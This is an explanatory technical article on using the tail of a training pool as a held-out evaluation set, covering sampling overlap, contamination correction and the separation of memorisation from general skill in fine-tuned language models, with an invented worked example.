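# Held-out tail splits of a training pool: telling in-distribution from off-distribution generalisation

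## The training pool and the three sets a model is scored on

A tail split is an evaluation set made up of the last items in a training pool. The training pool is the finite list of items (prompts, tasks or labelled examples) available for training a machine-learning model, and each selection of an item for a training step is a draw. Developers who use a tail split score the trained model on it and on items from a different source. Comparing the two scores helps them judge whether the model has learned the task in general or something narrower that depends on where the pool came from.

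The construction does not seem to have its own name in the research literature. It is best understood as a practice that combines known parts, most of which are older than the language models people now apply them to.

### Training on draws

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a worked answer and adjusts the model's parameters to make that answer more probable. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) describes this as minimising the negative log-likelihood of demonstrations that the model did not produce itself.

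In reinforcement learning on prompts, the model generates a group of answers to the drawn prompt without being given a worked answer. A checker then assigns each answer a reward. *F-GRPO* (2026) uses one reward value for correct answers and a lower one for wrong answers. The update makes the answers with higher rewards more probable.

Each time training draws an item from the pool, it changes the parameters in a direction that improves results on that item. Developers usually want the model to improve on items it was not trained on, and to state that goal precisely they need the idea of a distribution, a process that produces each possible item with some probability. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, treat the training prompts as a fixed set of *m* prompts drawn independently from a wider distribution. They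 call the model's expected reward over that distribution its population reward, though training uses only the *m* prompts.

An item is in-distribution if it came from the same process as the training pool, and off-distribution if it came from a different one. Many papers call the latter "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A held-out set contains items that developers keep out of training so they can score the model on them afterwards.

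How many items stay undrawn depends on the sampler. Sampling without replacement doesn't repeat any item until the whole pool has been drawn. One such full pass, called an epoch, leaves no item undrawn. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example of 1,000 training examples in batches of 50, where an epoch takes 20 iterations. Sampling with replacement returns each item to the pool after its draw, so one item may come up three times before another comes up at all. A run shorter than an epoch always leaves some items undrawn, and a longer run that samples with replacement very often does too.

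### Why a score on drawn items is too high

Suppose a model trains on a word problem about two trains whose answer is 42. The update may strengthen a skill that is useful for any problem of that kind, such as turning a sentence about speeds into an equation. It may also strengthen the link between this particular text and the number 42, and learning links of this sort is called overfitting. Both changes raise the score if the same problem appears in a test, but only the first helps on a new problem. A score on items drawn for training therefore combines both effects.

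Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) give some evidence that this happens in reinforcement learning in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*. They trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on a set of arithmetic puzzles, once with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and once with a variant. Every ten steps, the variant broke the accumulated change in the weights into components and kept only the largest one. Standard GRPO earned much higher rewards during training, but its accuracy on the test set was only marginally better. However, this comparison is between two training methods and does not directly measure how far one model's score drops between drawn and undrawn items.

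Using training reward as a stand-in for a score on drawn items can also mislead. In reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt before it is updated on it, so the reward logged the first time a prompt comes up is a score on an item that has not yet influenced the model. To get a score on drawn items, developers have to test the finished model on them again.

A model can learn something real even when its training score overstates the gain. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run in which mean reward on a held-out validation set rose from 0.022 before reinforcement learning to a peak of 0.581 at step 430. Reward on the training items was higher on average, and the two curves diverged late in the run, which the paper interprets as a sign of overfitting. Most of the improvement still appeared on the held-out items.

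Zhu and colleagues offer a formal account of how much to discount a score on training prompts. Their theorem gives a floor for the population reward that holds with probability at least 1 − δ: the average reward on the *m* training prompts, minus a penalty. If the model answers each prompt many times, so that luck in generating answers averages out, the penalty comes close to

$$\Delta\sqrt{\frac{C\log 2+2\log C+\log(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

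Here Δ is the range of the reward (1 if answers are scored 0 or 1) and *C* is the number of bits needed to describe how training changed the model. A change that takes many bits to describe can store details of individual prompts. The penalty grows with *C* and shrinks with more training prompts.

The terms in *C* vanish when the choice of model did not depend on the test items. Zhu and colleagues prove this for a labelled set from a different distribution, where only ordinary sampling error remains, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of test items. The same reasoning applies to in-distribution items that had no influence on training, which is the mathematical case for holding items out. In their four experiments, which each used roughly 439,000 to 2.5 million prompts, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6–11% of the accuracy measured on training prompts. Because the penalty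 is a worst-case allowance, training accuracy may have overstated true accuracy by much less.

### Three sets, three kinds of learning

With a pool that training has only partly used, and a second source of items for the same task, there are three places to look for improvement. One is the set of drawn items. Another is the set of pool items that training never drew, and the last is the set of items from the other source. What a model has learned determines where it improves:

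| What the model learned | Drawn items | Undrawn pool items | Items from another source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item memorisation | better | no better | no better |
| Pool-specific learning | better | better | no better |
| General skill | better | better | better |

Item memorisation is improvement that holds only on items drawn in training, such as the remembered 42. Pool-specific learning is improvement that extends to undrawn items of the pool but not to items from other sources. For example, if every problem in a pool has a whole-number answer and mentions its quantities in the order the solution needs them, a model can use both regularities on problems it wasn't trained on, but lose the benefit on problems written by someone else. General skill is improvement that holds on items of the same task from any source.

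The rows are pure cases, and a real run will usually mix them, so the differences between neighbouring columns are more informative than any single column. A drop in score from drawn to undrawn pool items suggests item memorisation, because the two sets have the same origin and differ in whether training used them. A drop from undrawn pool items to the other source suggests pool-specific learning, although the other source may also be harder.

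Researchers use the word "memorisation" for several things. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) adopts a common strict definition, under which a model has memorised a passage of training text if it reproduces the passage exactly when given the words that come before it. Item memorisation in the table is measured by scores, and a model can score better only on drawn items without being able to recite any of them.

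Papers that compare supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning are less strict. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" to work by Chu and colleagues in 2025. The evidence in this debate is often just two scores, one in-distribution and one off-distribution. For example, *WinDOM* (2026), a study of models that click on the right element of a computer screen, reports that supervised fine-tuning raised in-distribution accuracy from 70.0% to 82.1% over 1,000 steps while lowering off-distribution accuracy, and calls this a "clean memorization signature". But two scores are not enough to distinguish the first row of the table from the second. If training never drew the in-distribution test items, the pattern is pool-specific learning, and the model need not have memorised any item.

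The training method doesn't settle in advance how well a model will generalise, either. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning generalised as well as reinforcement learning when both had the same budget of model-generated answers. The off-distribution gain is also sometimes no smaller than the in-distribution gain. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) added reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning on a synthetic set of fault-diagnosis tasks. They measured a further gain of 0.22 points in-distribution (95% interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 points off-distribution (0.02 to 0.68). These intervals overlap too much to conclude that either gain is larger.

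### Ng's training-dev set

The three-set comparison goes back at least to Andrew Ng's book *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022; draft 2018), which considers a team building a cat detector for a mobile app. The team trains the detector on a mixture of internet images and users' photographs, but tunes and tests it only on users' photographs. Those evaluation images form the "dev set", short for development set.

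Suppose the detector makes 1% errors on its training images and 10% on the dev set. In his lecture *Bias and variance with mismatched data distributions*, Ng points out that the dev images are both new to the model and from a different distribution, so we can't tell which difference caused the nine extra points. He recommends shuffling the training data and holding out part of it as a training-dev set. If the error on this set is 9%, the model does poorly even on new images from the training distribution, and Ng diagnoses high variance. If it is 1.5%, the model does well on new images from the training distribution but poorly on those from the dev distribution, which he calls data mismatch. He had recommended the same split in an earlier talk, *Nuts and Bolts of Applying Deep Learning*.

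Ng's training set corresponds to the drawn items, his training-dev set to the undrawn pool items, and his dev set to the items from another source. What he calls variance is close to item memorisation, and what he calls data mismatch is close to pool-specific learning. Ng takes a random piece of the data as his training-dev set and excludes it from training entirely. A tail split instead takes the end of the list, and the sampler may still be able to draw from it.

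Ng also noticed that error depends on how hard each set is. In one of his speech-recognition examples, the error is 10% on the training-dev set and only 6% on the dev set, so the model seems to do better on unfamiliar data. He suggests measuring human error on both kinds of data as a reference. For a fine-tuned language model, a more convenient reference is the base model, which is the model before the training under study. Scoring it on the same sets gives the starting score for each.

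### An invented example

In this invented example, a developer has a training pool of 20,000 math word problems in a stored order, and the last 500 form the tail split. Training makes 4,000 uniform random draws, with replacement, from the whole pool, including the tail. The developer also collects 500 word problems from another source and does not train on them.

Because the sampler draws from the whole pool, on average about 91 of the 500 tail problems (18%) will have come up during the run. The tail is therefore only approximately disjoint from the training data, and it is an approximate stand-in for the pool items that were not drawn. The developer does not score the drawn items separately.

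The base model solves 200 of the 500 problems in the tail (40%), and the trained model solves 350 (70%). On the 500 problems from the other source, the base model solves 190 (38%) and the trained model solves 220 (44%).

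## What "the tail" means and how the split is cut

In the invented example, the tail is problems 19,501 to 20,000 in the list. "Tail" can also mean the newest or the rarest items in a collection, which make quite different test sets. A tail is a fair sample of the pool, and therefore an in-distribution set, only if it is defined by position and the pool has been shuffled.

### Position, recency and rarity

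Keras, a widely used library for training neural networks, has a setting that cuts a tail by position. The user gives a fraction, and Keras holds out that share of the data from training and scores the model on it after every epoch. According to Keras' *Model training APIs*, the library takes this share from the end of the data before shuffling. The validation set therefore consists of whatever the user stored last, even though Keras shuffles the training data before each epoch by default.

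*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026), a paper on models that write TikZ programs (code that draws figures), takes its tail by date. Its 1,095 test figures all come from records dated between January and mid-July 2026. Such a set is good for testing whether a model can handle new material, since a model with older training data is unlikely to have been trained on them. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, a review of 257 papers, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) list chronological splits among the remedies for badly chosen test sets, though they add that the right split depends on its purpose. A recent tail is less suitable for testing whether a model has fitted its pool, because subjects and styles change over time, and that alone could lower the score on newer items.

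In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) built test sets from rare items. They scored each item by the total log-probability that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gave to its text. The lowest-scoring items became the evaluation set and the rest became the training set. In the main version, they first fine-tuned GPT-2 on the dataset. They divided the data into three parts and scored each part with a copy fine-tuned on the other two, so that no copy scored text it had been fine-tuned on.

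| Dataset and task | Model | Accuracy, random split | Accuracy, likelihood split | Relative rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIDER: turn a question into a database query | T5-base | 78.6% | 66.0% | 59% |
| SNLI: judge whether one sentence follows from another | ELECTRA-large | 91.0% | 82.6% | 93% |
| BOOLQ: answer a yes/no question about a passage | RoBERTa-large | 84.4% | 79.3% | 33% |

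Long texts get low total probabilities, so the rare items could be harder just because they are longer. When Godbole and Jia cut the split within groups of similar length, accuracy on SPIDER recovered to 71.3%, but on SNLI it fell slightly further, to 81.6%. A harder mix of items doesn't explain the whole drop either. SPIDER grades its queries by difficulty, and in a variant of the split that used GPT-2 without fine-tuning, the share of "extra hard" queries rose from 16% to 25%. Adjusting the random-split results for this harder mix predicts a fall in accuracy from 81% to about 77%, but T5-base scored 65%.

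They also reversed the split, training on the rare items and testing on the common ones. Accuracy was about the same as or higher than on a random split, with ELECTRA-large reaching 96.7% on SNLI. A mismatch between training and test items therefore doesn't always lower the score.

Rarity can also refer to extreme values. In *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble*, Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) used a simple statistical model to find the two most influential numerical features in tabular data. They kept a row out of training if it fell in the lowest or highest 2.5% on either feature. If the two features are independent, this removes 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the rows. The test set contained about 20% of the data and was filled out with ordinary rows, so only about half of its rows were extreme.

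On California housing data, typical prediction error rose from about 0.10 to 0.18 for the two ensemble methods, which combine several predictors, and to 0.54 for the other two methods. On a set of 442 diabetes patients, the error hardly changed, so extreme rows are not necessarily harder to predict.

Godbole and Jia correctly point out that none of their individual test items is truly off-distribution, because one collection process produced the whole dataset. But putting the least likely items on one side of the split makes the two sides differ as sets, so the score on the rare side is a poor estimate of the score on undrawn pool items in general.

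### When the end of the pool differs from the rest

An unshuffled pool can have the same problem by accident. The iris dataset, a standard teaching example, lists 150 flowers species by species. Its last 50 rows all belong to one species, so a model trained on the first 100 would have no examples of that species.

A developer may append a new source to an existing pool of prompts, add problems as they arrive, or sort the pool from easy to hard so that training can start with the easy ones. The tail is then all one source, all recent or all hard. A hard tail makes the in-distribution score too low, which shrinks or even reverses its gap with the off-distribution score. If the tail is all one source, the developer is comparing two particular sources, which may both be atypical of the pool.

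The developer can check whether the tail differs from the rest of the pool by scoring the base model on the tail and on a random sample of the rest before training starts. This takes little compute, and any difference in scores comes from the items themselves or from chance. The trained model can't be used for this check because the random sample would include items it had trained on.

In the invented example, suppose the base model solves 205 of 500 problems picked at random from the first 19,500 (41%), compared with 40% in the tail. The standard error of the difference, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is about 3.1 points, so a one-point difference is no cause for concern. If the developer had stored the pool from easy to hard, the model might have solved 55% of the random sample, which is 15 points more than in the tail, or nearly five standard errors.

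With 500 items on each side, though, the check would miss a true difference of five points more often than not. Scoring the base model on more of the pool helps only a little, because the tail still has 500 items.

Equal scores also don't show that the content is the same, since a base model may find geometry and arithmetic equally hard. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) compares content more directly, using an embedding model that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The study measures how similar each of 150 evaluation prompts is to its nearest training prompt, then does the same for each training prompt against all the others. For a fair sample of the pool, the two sets of similarities should look alike. The evaluation prompts were newly written, and the study concludes that they mostly ask new questions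 on topics the training data covers.

Summary statistics are simpler to compare but can mislead. *ABD* (2026), a benchmark in which models infer logical rules from small example worlds, reports that the worlds in its prompts and its held-out worlds have closely matching averages, and takes this as confirmation that both come from the same distribution. However, *ABD* added worlds to the prompts specifically to defeat shortcuts, and did not do this for the held-out set. This may have introduced differences that similar averages can't rule out.

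Shuffling has a drawback when neighbouring items belong together. In a well-known dataset of handwritten digits, neighbouring images often come from the same writer. *Sample grouping*, a course page from the French computing institute Inria, compares ways of splitting digit images, starting with one that doesn't shuffle. Shuffled and unshuffled splits of such a dataset both give valid results. An unshuffled tail mostly tests the model on new writers, so it doesn't match the pool. A shuffled tail does match, but the test is easier because digits by the same writer appear on both sides of the cut.

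### Cutting the split

The full procedure has six steps:

1. Remove duplicates, because two copies of a problem could otherwise land on opposite sides of the cut. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), a study that trains image generators on captions, started with 118,287 captions and kept 117,574 after this step. Near-duplicates take more work to find.
2. Shuffle the pool once and record the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. With the same seed and software, anyone can reproduce the order.
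3. Cut off the last *n* items. TensorFlow's *split dataset* documents a function that can shuffle with a given seed and make the cut in a single call.
4. Freeze both lists by saving the identifier of every item. The instruction "take the last 500" is not enough, since it picks out different items as soon as someone adds to the pool.
5. Remove the tail from the sampler. The developer in the invented example skipped this step.
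6. Log every draw, with the item's identifier and the training step.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* removes captions that nearly match its benchmarks and freezes the remaining 117,383 as its prompt pool. For each training seed, a controlled sampler shuffles the pool and takes the first 2,000 prompts without replacement. The study doesn't use a tail split, but the end of each shuffled list would be safe to test that seed's run on, because no run gets that far in its own list.

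Each shuffle seed produces a new order and therefore a new tail. To compare several runs on the same items, a developer should cut the tail first and then reshuffle only the remaining items for each run.

Without the log, nobody can reconstruct the draws with confidence later. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) trained on 1,063 prompts from the same task families as its evaluation prompts. Its public record contains no check for items shared between the two sets, so the study claims separation only for five items that it explicitly held out. With a log and stable identifiers, the check would take a few lines of code.

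The tail can influence the model in ways that a log of draws doesn't record. If developers use the tail score to choose between checkpoints (saved versions of the model), they favour versions that happen to do well on those particular items, and Zhu and colleagues' result for independent test items would no longer apply. To address this, *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* uses 150 of its held-out figures to choose checkpoints and develop the method, and keeps the other 945 for one final evaluation. A developer can divide a tail in the same way.

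### How large the tail should be

The size follows from how much chance error the developer is prepared to accept. If a model solves a proportion *p* of *n* independently sampled items, with one answer to each, the standard error of its score is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{p(1-p)}{SE^2}$$

The error is largest at *p* = 0.5, which makes that the safe value to plan with. For the invented pool of 20,000 problems:

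| Tail size | Standard error at *p* = 0.5 | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 0.5% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 50% |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many held-out items, none of which can be used for training. A tail of 500 items is large enough to detect a rise from 40% to 70%, but too small to distinguish two training methods that differ by one percentage point. Dhar and colleagues warn that small samples make real effects easy to miss and lead to overestimates of those that are detected. They recommend choosing the sample size based on the smallest effect that matters.

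Asking the model each question several times helps less than it might seem. With *k* answers per item, the squared standard error becomes

$$SE^2=\frac{\sigma_{\text{items}}^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{answers}}^2}{nk}$$

Here σ²<sub>items</sub> measures how much the model's chance of success varies from item to item, and σ²<sub>answers</sub> measures the luck in individual answers. More answers per item shrink only the second term. *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* acknowledges this problem in its own design. Its confidence intervals treat the rated outputs as independent, although they all come from eight task templates with 20 repeats each.

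### ScaleRL's held-out prompts

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used a clean version of this split in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They wanted to predict the results of long reinforcement-learning runs from their early stages, and developed the ScaleRL training recipe. They held out 1,000 random prompts from Polaris-53k, a dataset of about 53,000 math problems, and trained on the rest. This is equivalent to shuffling the dataset and holding out the last 1,000 prompts.

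They held the prompts out because their runs lasted several epochs. At 48 prompts per step, their standard setting, one pass through the remaining 52,000 or so takes about 1,100 steps. If the 1,000 prompts had stayed in the sampler, training would have drawn them all by the end of the first epoch. Every 100 steps, the model answered each held-out prompt 16 times, and the average pass rate gave one point on the curve they used for prediction.

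By the formula above, the standard error from the choice of 1,000 prompts is at most 1.6 points. Khatri and colleagues also repeated the ScaleRL run three times and estimated a margin of about 2 points on the pass rate at which the fitted curve levels off. A larger held-out set would not reduce this variation between runs.

Their final recipe drops a prompt from all later epochs once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%. Late in a run, the model therefore trains on prompts that are harder on average than the original pool. The held-out prompts are still in-distribution for that pool, but they no longer match the mix of prompts the model is training on.

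The held-out score generally rose with scores on outside benchmarks. In runs with smaller batches, though, benchmark scores stopped improving early while the held-out score kept rising, so a developer watching only the held-out prompts would have missed the stall.

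## Why uniform sampling leaves the split only approximately disjoint

A training program that reads the pool in stored order reaches the tail last. In the invented example, 4,000 draws in stored order would use problems 1 to 4,000 and leave the last 500 untouched. A uniform sampler is equally likely to pick any of the 20,000 problems on each draw, so training will almost certainly use some of the tail unless the developer excludes it from sampling.

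### How much of the tail training draws

Let *N* be the number of items in the pool and *S* the number of draws. Under sampling with replacement, a single draw picks a given item with probability 1/*N* and misses it with probability 1 − 1/*N*. The draws are independent, so all *S* of them miss the item with probability (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*S*</sup>. The expected overlap is the chance that at least one draw hits it:

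$$\text{overlap}=1-\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{S}\approx 1-e^{-S/N}$$

The approximation is nearly exact for a pool of thousands of items. The size of the tail doesn't appear in the formula, so it doesn't affect the expected overlap.

Without replacement, the expected overlap during the first epoch is simply *S*/*N*, provided the program shuffles the pool first.

| *S*/*N* | Draws from the invented pool | Overlap with replacement | Overlap without replacement |
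|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 4,000 | 18.1% | 20% |
| 1 | 20,000 | 63.2% | 100% |
| 3 | 60,000 | 95.0% | 100% |

Because sampling is with replacement, about 375 of the 4,000 draws in the example are repeats, leaving about 3,625 different problems. "Approximately disjoint" is reasonable for the first row but somewhat overstates the separation in the second. By the third row, most of the tail is training data and the term no longer fits. After 60,000 draws, about 25 of the 500 tail problems would still be undrawn, but a score on 25 problems has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points.

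In the example, the number of tail problems drawn averages 91, with a standard deviation of about 8.5, so roughly 95% of runs would draw between 74 and 108. On average, training draws 82 of these problems once, 8 twice and fewer than one three times or more.

### Why some overlap is practically certain

The chance of a perfectly clean tail does depend on its size. If the tail has *T* items, one draw misses all of them with probability 1 − *T*/*N*, so *S* draws with replacement all miss the tail with probability

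$$P(\text{no overlap})=\left(1-\frac{T}{N}\right)^{S}$$

In the example this is 0.975<sup>4,000</sup>, or about 10<sup>−44</sup>. A clean tail is already less likely than not after 28 draws.

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, use the same mathematics to estimate how likely a language model's training text is to contain test questions. They imagine a benchmark of 10,000 problems out of a trillion possible ones, and a training corpus made of 100 billion random samples from that trillion. At least one benchmark problem is then practically certain to be in the corpus, but the expected share of the benchmark that appears there is only 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or 9.5%. The effect of overlap on the score depends on this share, so we can infer little about the size of the effect just from knowing that some overlap exists.

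Their model also covers uneven sampling, where each item has its own probability of being drawn. They point out that popular material is overrepresented in real corpora, which usually makes overlap more likely than the uniform formula predicts. A training pool can have the same problem if its sampler draws some items more often than others. If the sampler in the example drew each tail problem twice as often as any other, the expected overlap would rise from 18% to 32%.

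### Correcting the score

Suppose the developer in the example consults the log of draws and finds that training drew exactly 91 of the 500 tail problems:

| Part of the tail (invented) | Problems | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn at least once | 91 | 75 | 82.4% |
| Undrawn | 409 | 275 | 67.2% |
| Whole tail | 500 | 350 | 70.0% |

The clean in-distribution score is 67.2%. Dropping the drawn problems costs little precision, since the standard error only rises from 2.0 to 2.3 points.

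The 2.8 points of inflation follow a simple rule. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, model a partly exposed test set as a mixture of clean items and seen items. In such a mixture, the average score shifts by the exposed share multiplied by the effect on each exposed item:

$$\text{inflation}=\text{overlap}\times(\text{drawn score}-\text{undrawn score})$$

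Here that is 0.182 × 15.2 = 2.8 points. Only the in-distribution score is inflated, because no training examples came from the other source. Uncorrected overlap therefore widens the gap between the two scores and makes the model look more dependent on its pool than it is.

Dropping the drawn items works because they were chosen at random. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, tested this in simulations with two language models, only one of which had test questions inserted into its training text. They built test sets of 500 questions, 30% of which that model had seen, and used the other model's answers to find the true clean score. When the seen questions were chosen at random, dropping them was enough to recover that score. When the seen questions were mostly hard, dropping them left an easier test and biased the result.

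A uniform sampler draws a random subset of the tail. If the sampler favours hard prompts, the undrawn part of the tail will be easier than the whole, and the developer will also have to estimate how the model would have done on the drawn prompts if it hadn't trained on them.

### If nobody logged the draws

Without a log, the developer can still put a floor under the clean score. The worst case is that the model solved every drawn problem, which leaves 259 solved problems among the 409 undrawn ones:

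$$\frac{350-91}{409}=63.3\%$$

The 91 is an expected value. If training drew 108 tail problems, two standard deviations more, the floor would be 242/392, or 61.7%. Both floors are pessimistic, because a model may fail to solve a problem it has trained on.

Inferring which items the model has seen from its behaviour is unlikely to replace the log. Wei, Li and colleagues tested several standard detectors, most of which rely on the probability the model assigns to an item's text. They scored each detector on how well it ranked seen items above unseen ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.56 on items that appeared once in the training text, and above 0.96 on items that appeared 64 or 256 times. The single copies were scattered through 500 billion tokens (word fragments), and an item drawn once during fine-tuning may be easier to detect. Still, a tail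 with 18% overlap consists mostly of items drawn once or not at all, which are the hardest for a detector to tell apart.

### Random draws as an experiment

Because training drew problems from the tail at random, the developer can treat the drawn and undrawn problems as the two groups in a small randomised trial. The groups have the same expected difficulty, so the difference between their scores estimates the effect of memorising individual problems.

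In the example the estimate is 15.2 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.824\times0.176}{91}+\frac{0.672\times0.328}{409}}=4.6\text{ points}$$

This gives a 95% interval from about 6 to 24 points. The developer can be fairly confident that this invented model memorised some items, but not about how strong the effect was. Scoring the base model on the same two groups would show whether the drawn problems happened to be easier.

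A uniform sampler draws from the tail at the same rate as from the rest of the pool, so the developer can run this comparison on the whole pool. Scoring all 3,625 or so drawn problems and an equal number of undrawn ones would cut the standard error to about 1 point. That takes far more compute than scoring 500 problems, but it doesn't require another training run.

Statisticians have long used undrawn items in this way. In bagging, they train many models, often decision trees, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the same data. If each sample has as many draws as there are items, it misses about 37% of them, as in the third row of the first table. The missed items are "out of bag" for the model trained on that sample. Statisticians can estimate the error of the combined models without a separate test set by predicting each item using only the models for which it is out of bag.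 This is called the out-of-bag estimate.

The 409 undrawn tail problems are out of bag for the example's single model. With only one model there is nothing to average over, so the result depends on one set of draws. A developer can get closer to the original method by repeating the run with different seeds and scoring each problem only with the models that didn't draw it. With five runs at 18% overlap, the chance that all five drew a given problem is about 1 in 5,000, so almost the whole tail is usable.

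Repeated runs also let the developer compare results on the same problem when it was drawn and when it wasn't, so the comparison doesn't depend on which group got the easier problems. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) uses this design with two runs per model and task type. Each of its 2,048 tasks asks the model to choose one of four values, and the right one depends on an arbitrary link that the model can't infer from the question. Singh randomly divided the tasks into halves and trained one adapter, a small set of extra weights, on each half. Every task therefore has a score from an adapter trained on its link and a score from one that wasn't. Training on the link raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, and general skill can't explain the rise because the answers are arbitrary.

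### Training on the test set itself

The effect of overlap depends on how much a model gains from training on an item. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025, Findings of ACL 2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested an extreme case by deliberately training models on the test set. They used the open language model Qwen2.5 in two sizes, with 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each of four benchmarks, they trained one copy of each model on the official training set and another, which they call the oracle, on the test set. They then scored both copies on the test set. The Oracle Performance Gap is the oracle's lead over the other copy, divided by the oracle's score.

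The benchmarks were MATH (competition mathematics), GSM8K (school word problems), DeepScaler (about 40,000 competition problems) and HeadQA (Spanish medical exam questions). The table below gives Chen and colleagues' scores in percent. The two "inflation" columns give the oracle's lead in points multiplied by the example's 18.1% overlap. "RL" is reinforcement learning and "SFT" is supervised fine-tuning.

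| Benchmark and model | Base model | RL on training set | RL on test set | Inflation, RL | SFT on training set | SFT on test set | Inflation, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.2 | 64.6 | 64.6 | 0.00 | 31.0 | 40.0 | 1.6 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.8 | 74.0 | 74.0 | −0.01 | 42.0 | 64.2 | 4.0 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.0 | 87.0 | 88.0 | 0.17 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 0.6 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4 | 91.7 | 91.9 | 0.03 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 0.7 |
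| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 | −0.05 | 22.6 | 27.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.7 | 42.4 | 42.6 | 0.05 | 23.5 | 36.8 | 2.4 |
| HeadQA, 3B | 55.0 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 0.06 | 41.2 | 55.0 | 2.5 |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.2 | 75.2 | 75.6 | 0.07 | 35.5 | 52.2 | 3.0 |

Under reinforcement learning, training on the test questions gave almost no advantage over training on other questions from the same benchmark. Both copies improved on the base model, and the lead of the oracle, the copy trained on the test questions, ranged from −0.3 to 0.9 points. At 18% overlap, the resulting inflation in the score is far below the 2-point standard error of a 500-item tail. Under supervised fine-tuning, the lead was 3 to 22 points, and for the 7B model the inflation at the same overlap exceeds that standard error on three of the four benchmarks.

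The contrast probably arises because supervised fine-tuning shows the model a full answer every time an item is drawn, while a draw in Chen and colleagues' reinforcement learning teaches the model almost nothing about the right answer if all five of its attempts are wrong.

The gap remained small in further checks with a second reinforcement-learning algorithm, a Llama model and three benchmarks outside mathematics. It was somewhat larger in a few settings, reaching 1.2 points on MATH when Chen and colleagues weakened the penalty for diverging from the base model.

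Both halves of the table have problems, though. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) mostly made the models worse. In five of the eight cases, even the copy trained on the test set scored below the base model on it. The large SFT gap therefore partly compares two models that fine-tuning made worse, and a better recipe might give a different result. For HeadQA, the scores after SFT on the test set match the base model's to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

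The reinforcement-learning comparison is uneven because the oracle trained on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, while the other models trained on its 7,473 training problems. Chen and colleagues also trained on smaller parts of the training set, and conclude that the gap stayed low at every size. But with 20% of the training set, which is close to the size of the test set, the 3B model scored 83.9% against the oracle's 88.0%, and the 7B model scored 89.6% against 91.9%. At 18% overlap, these gaps of 4.1 and 2.3 points would inflate a tail score by 0.7 and 0.4 points. That is still small, but it is several times the estimate from the full-size comparison.

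Chen and colleagues blame the lack of a gap on the benchmarks, whose training and test questions are so similar that new questions are hardly a test. For a tail split, the same result means overlap does little harm under reinforcement learning. But it doesn't show that the skill is general. In the same paper, a model's gains shrank as problems became less similar to its training set, and eventually turned negative.

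Training on test questions can have much larger effects. Srivastava and colleagues report that training a 7B version of Qwen2.5 on the test sets raised its score from 83.2% to 99.1% on GSM8K and from 52.4% to 97.8% on MATH. Training on other problems would also have produced part of that rise. If the whole 45-point rise on MATH came from memorising the test questions, an 18% overlap would add about 8 points to a tail score.

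### What a single draw is worth

Chen and colleagues trained for five epochs, and Singh's adapters trained on each link 64 times, with 32 copies in each of two formats. In the invented run, by contrast, about nine in ten of the drawn tail problems came up only once. No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of drawing a problem only once in reinforcement-learning fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict large amounts of text.

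The models in the spiking simulations come from *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). *Hubble* randomly assigned test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the pretraining text. In models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on the benchmarks PopQA (trivia), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and PIQA (everyday physical reasoning). The models mostly did no better on questions with zero copies, so they had memorised individual questions with little benefit for others of the same kind.

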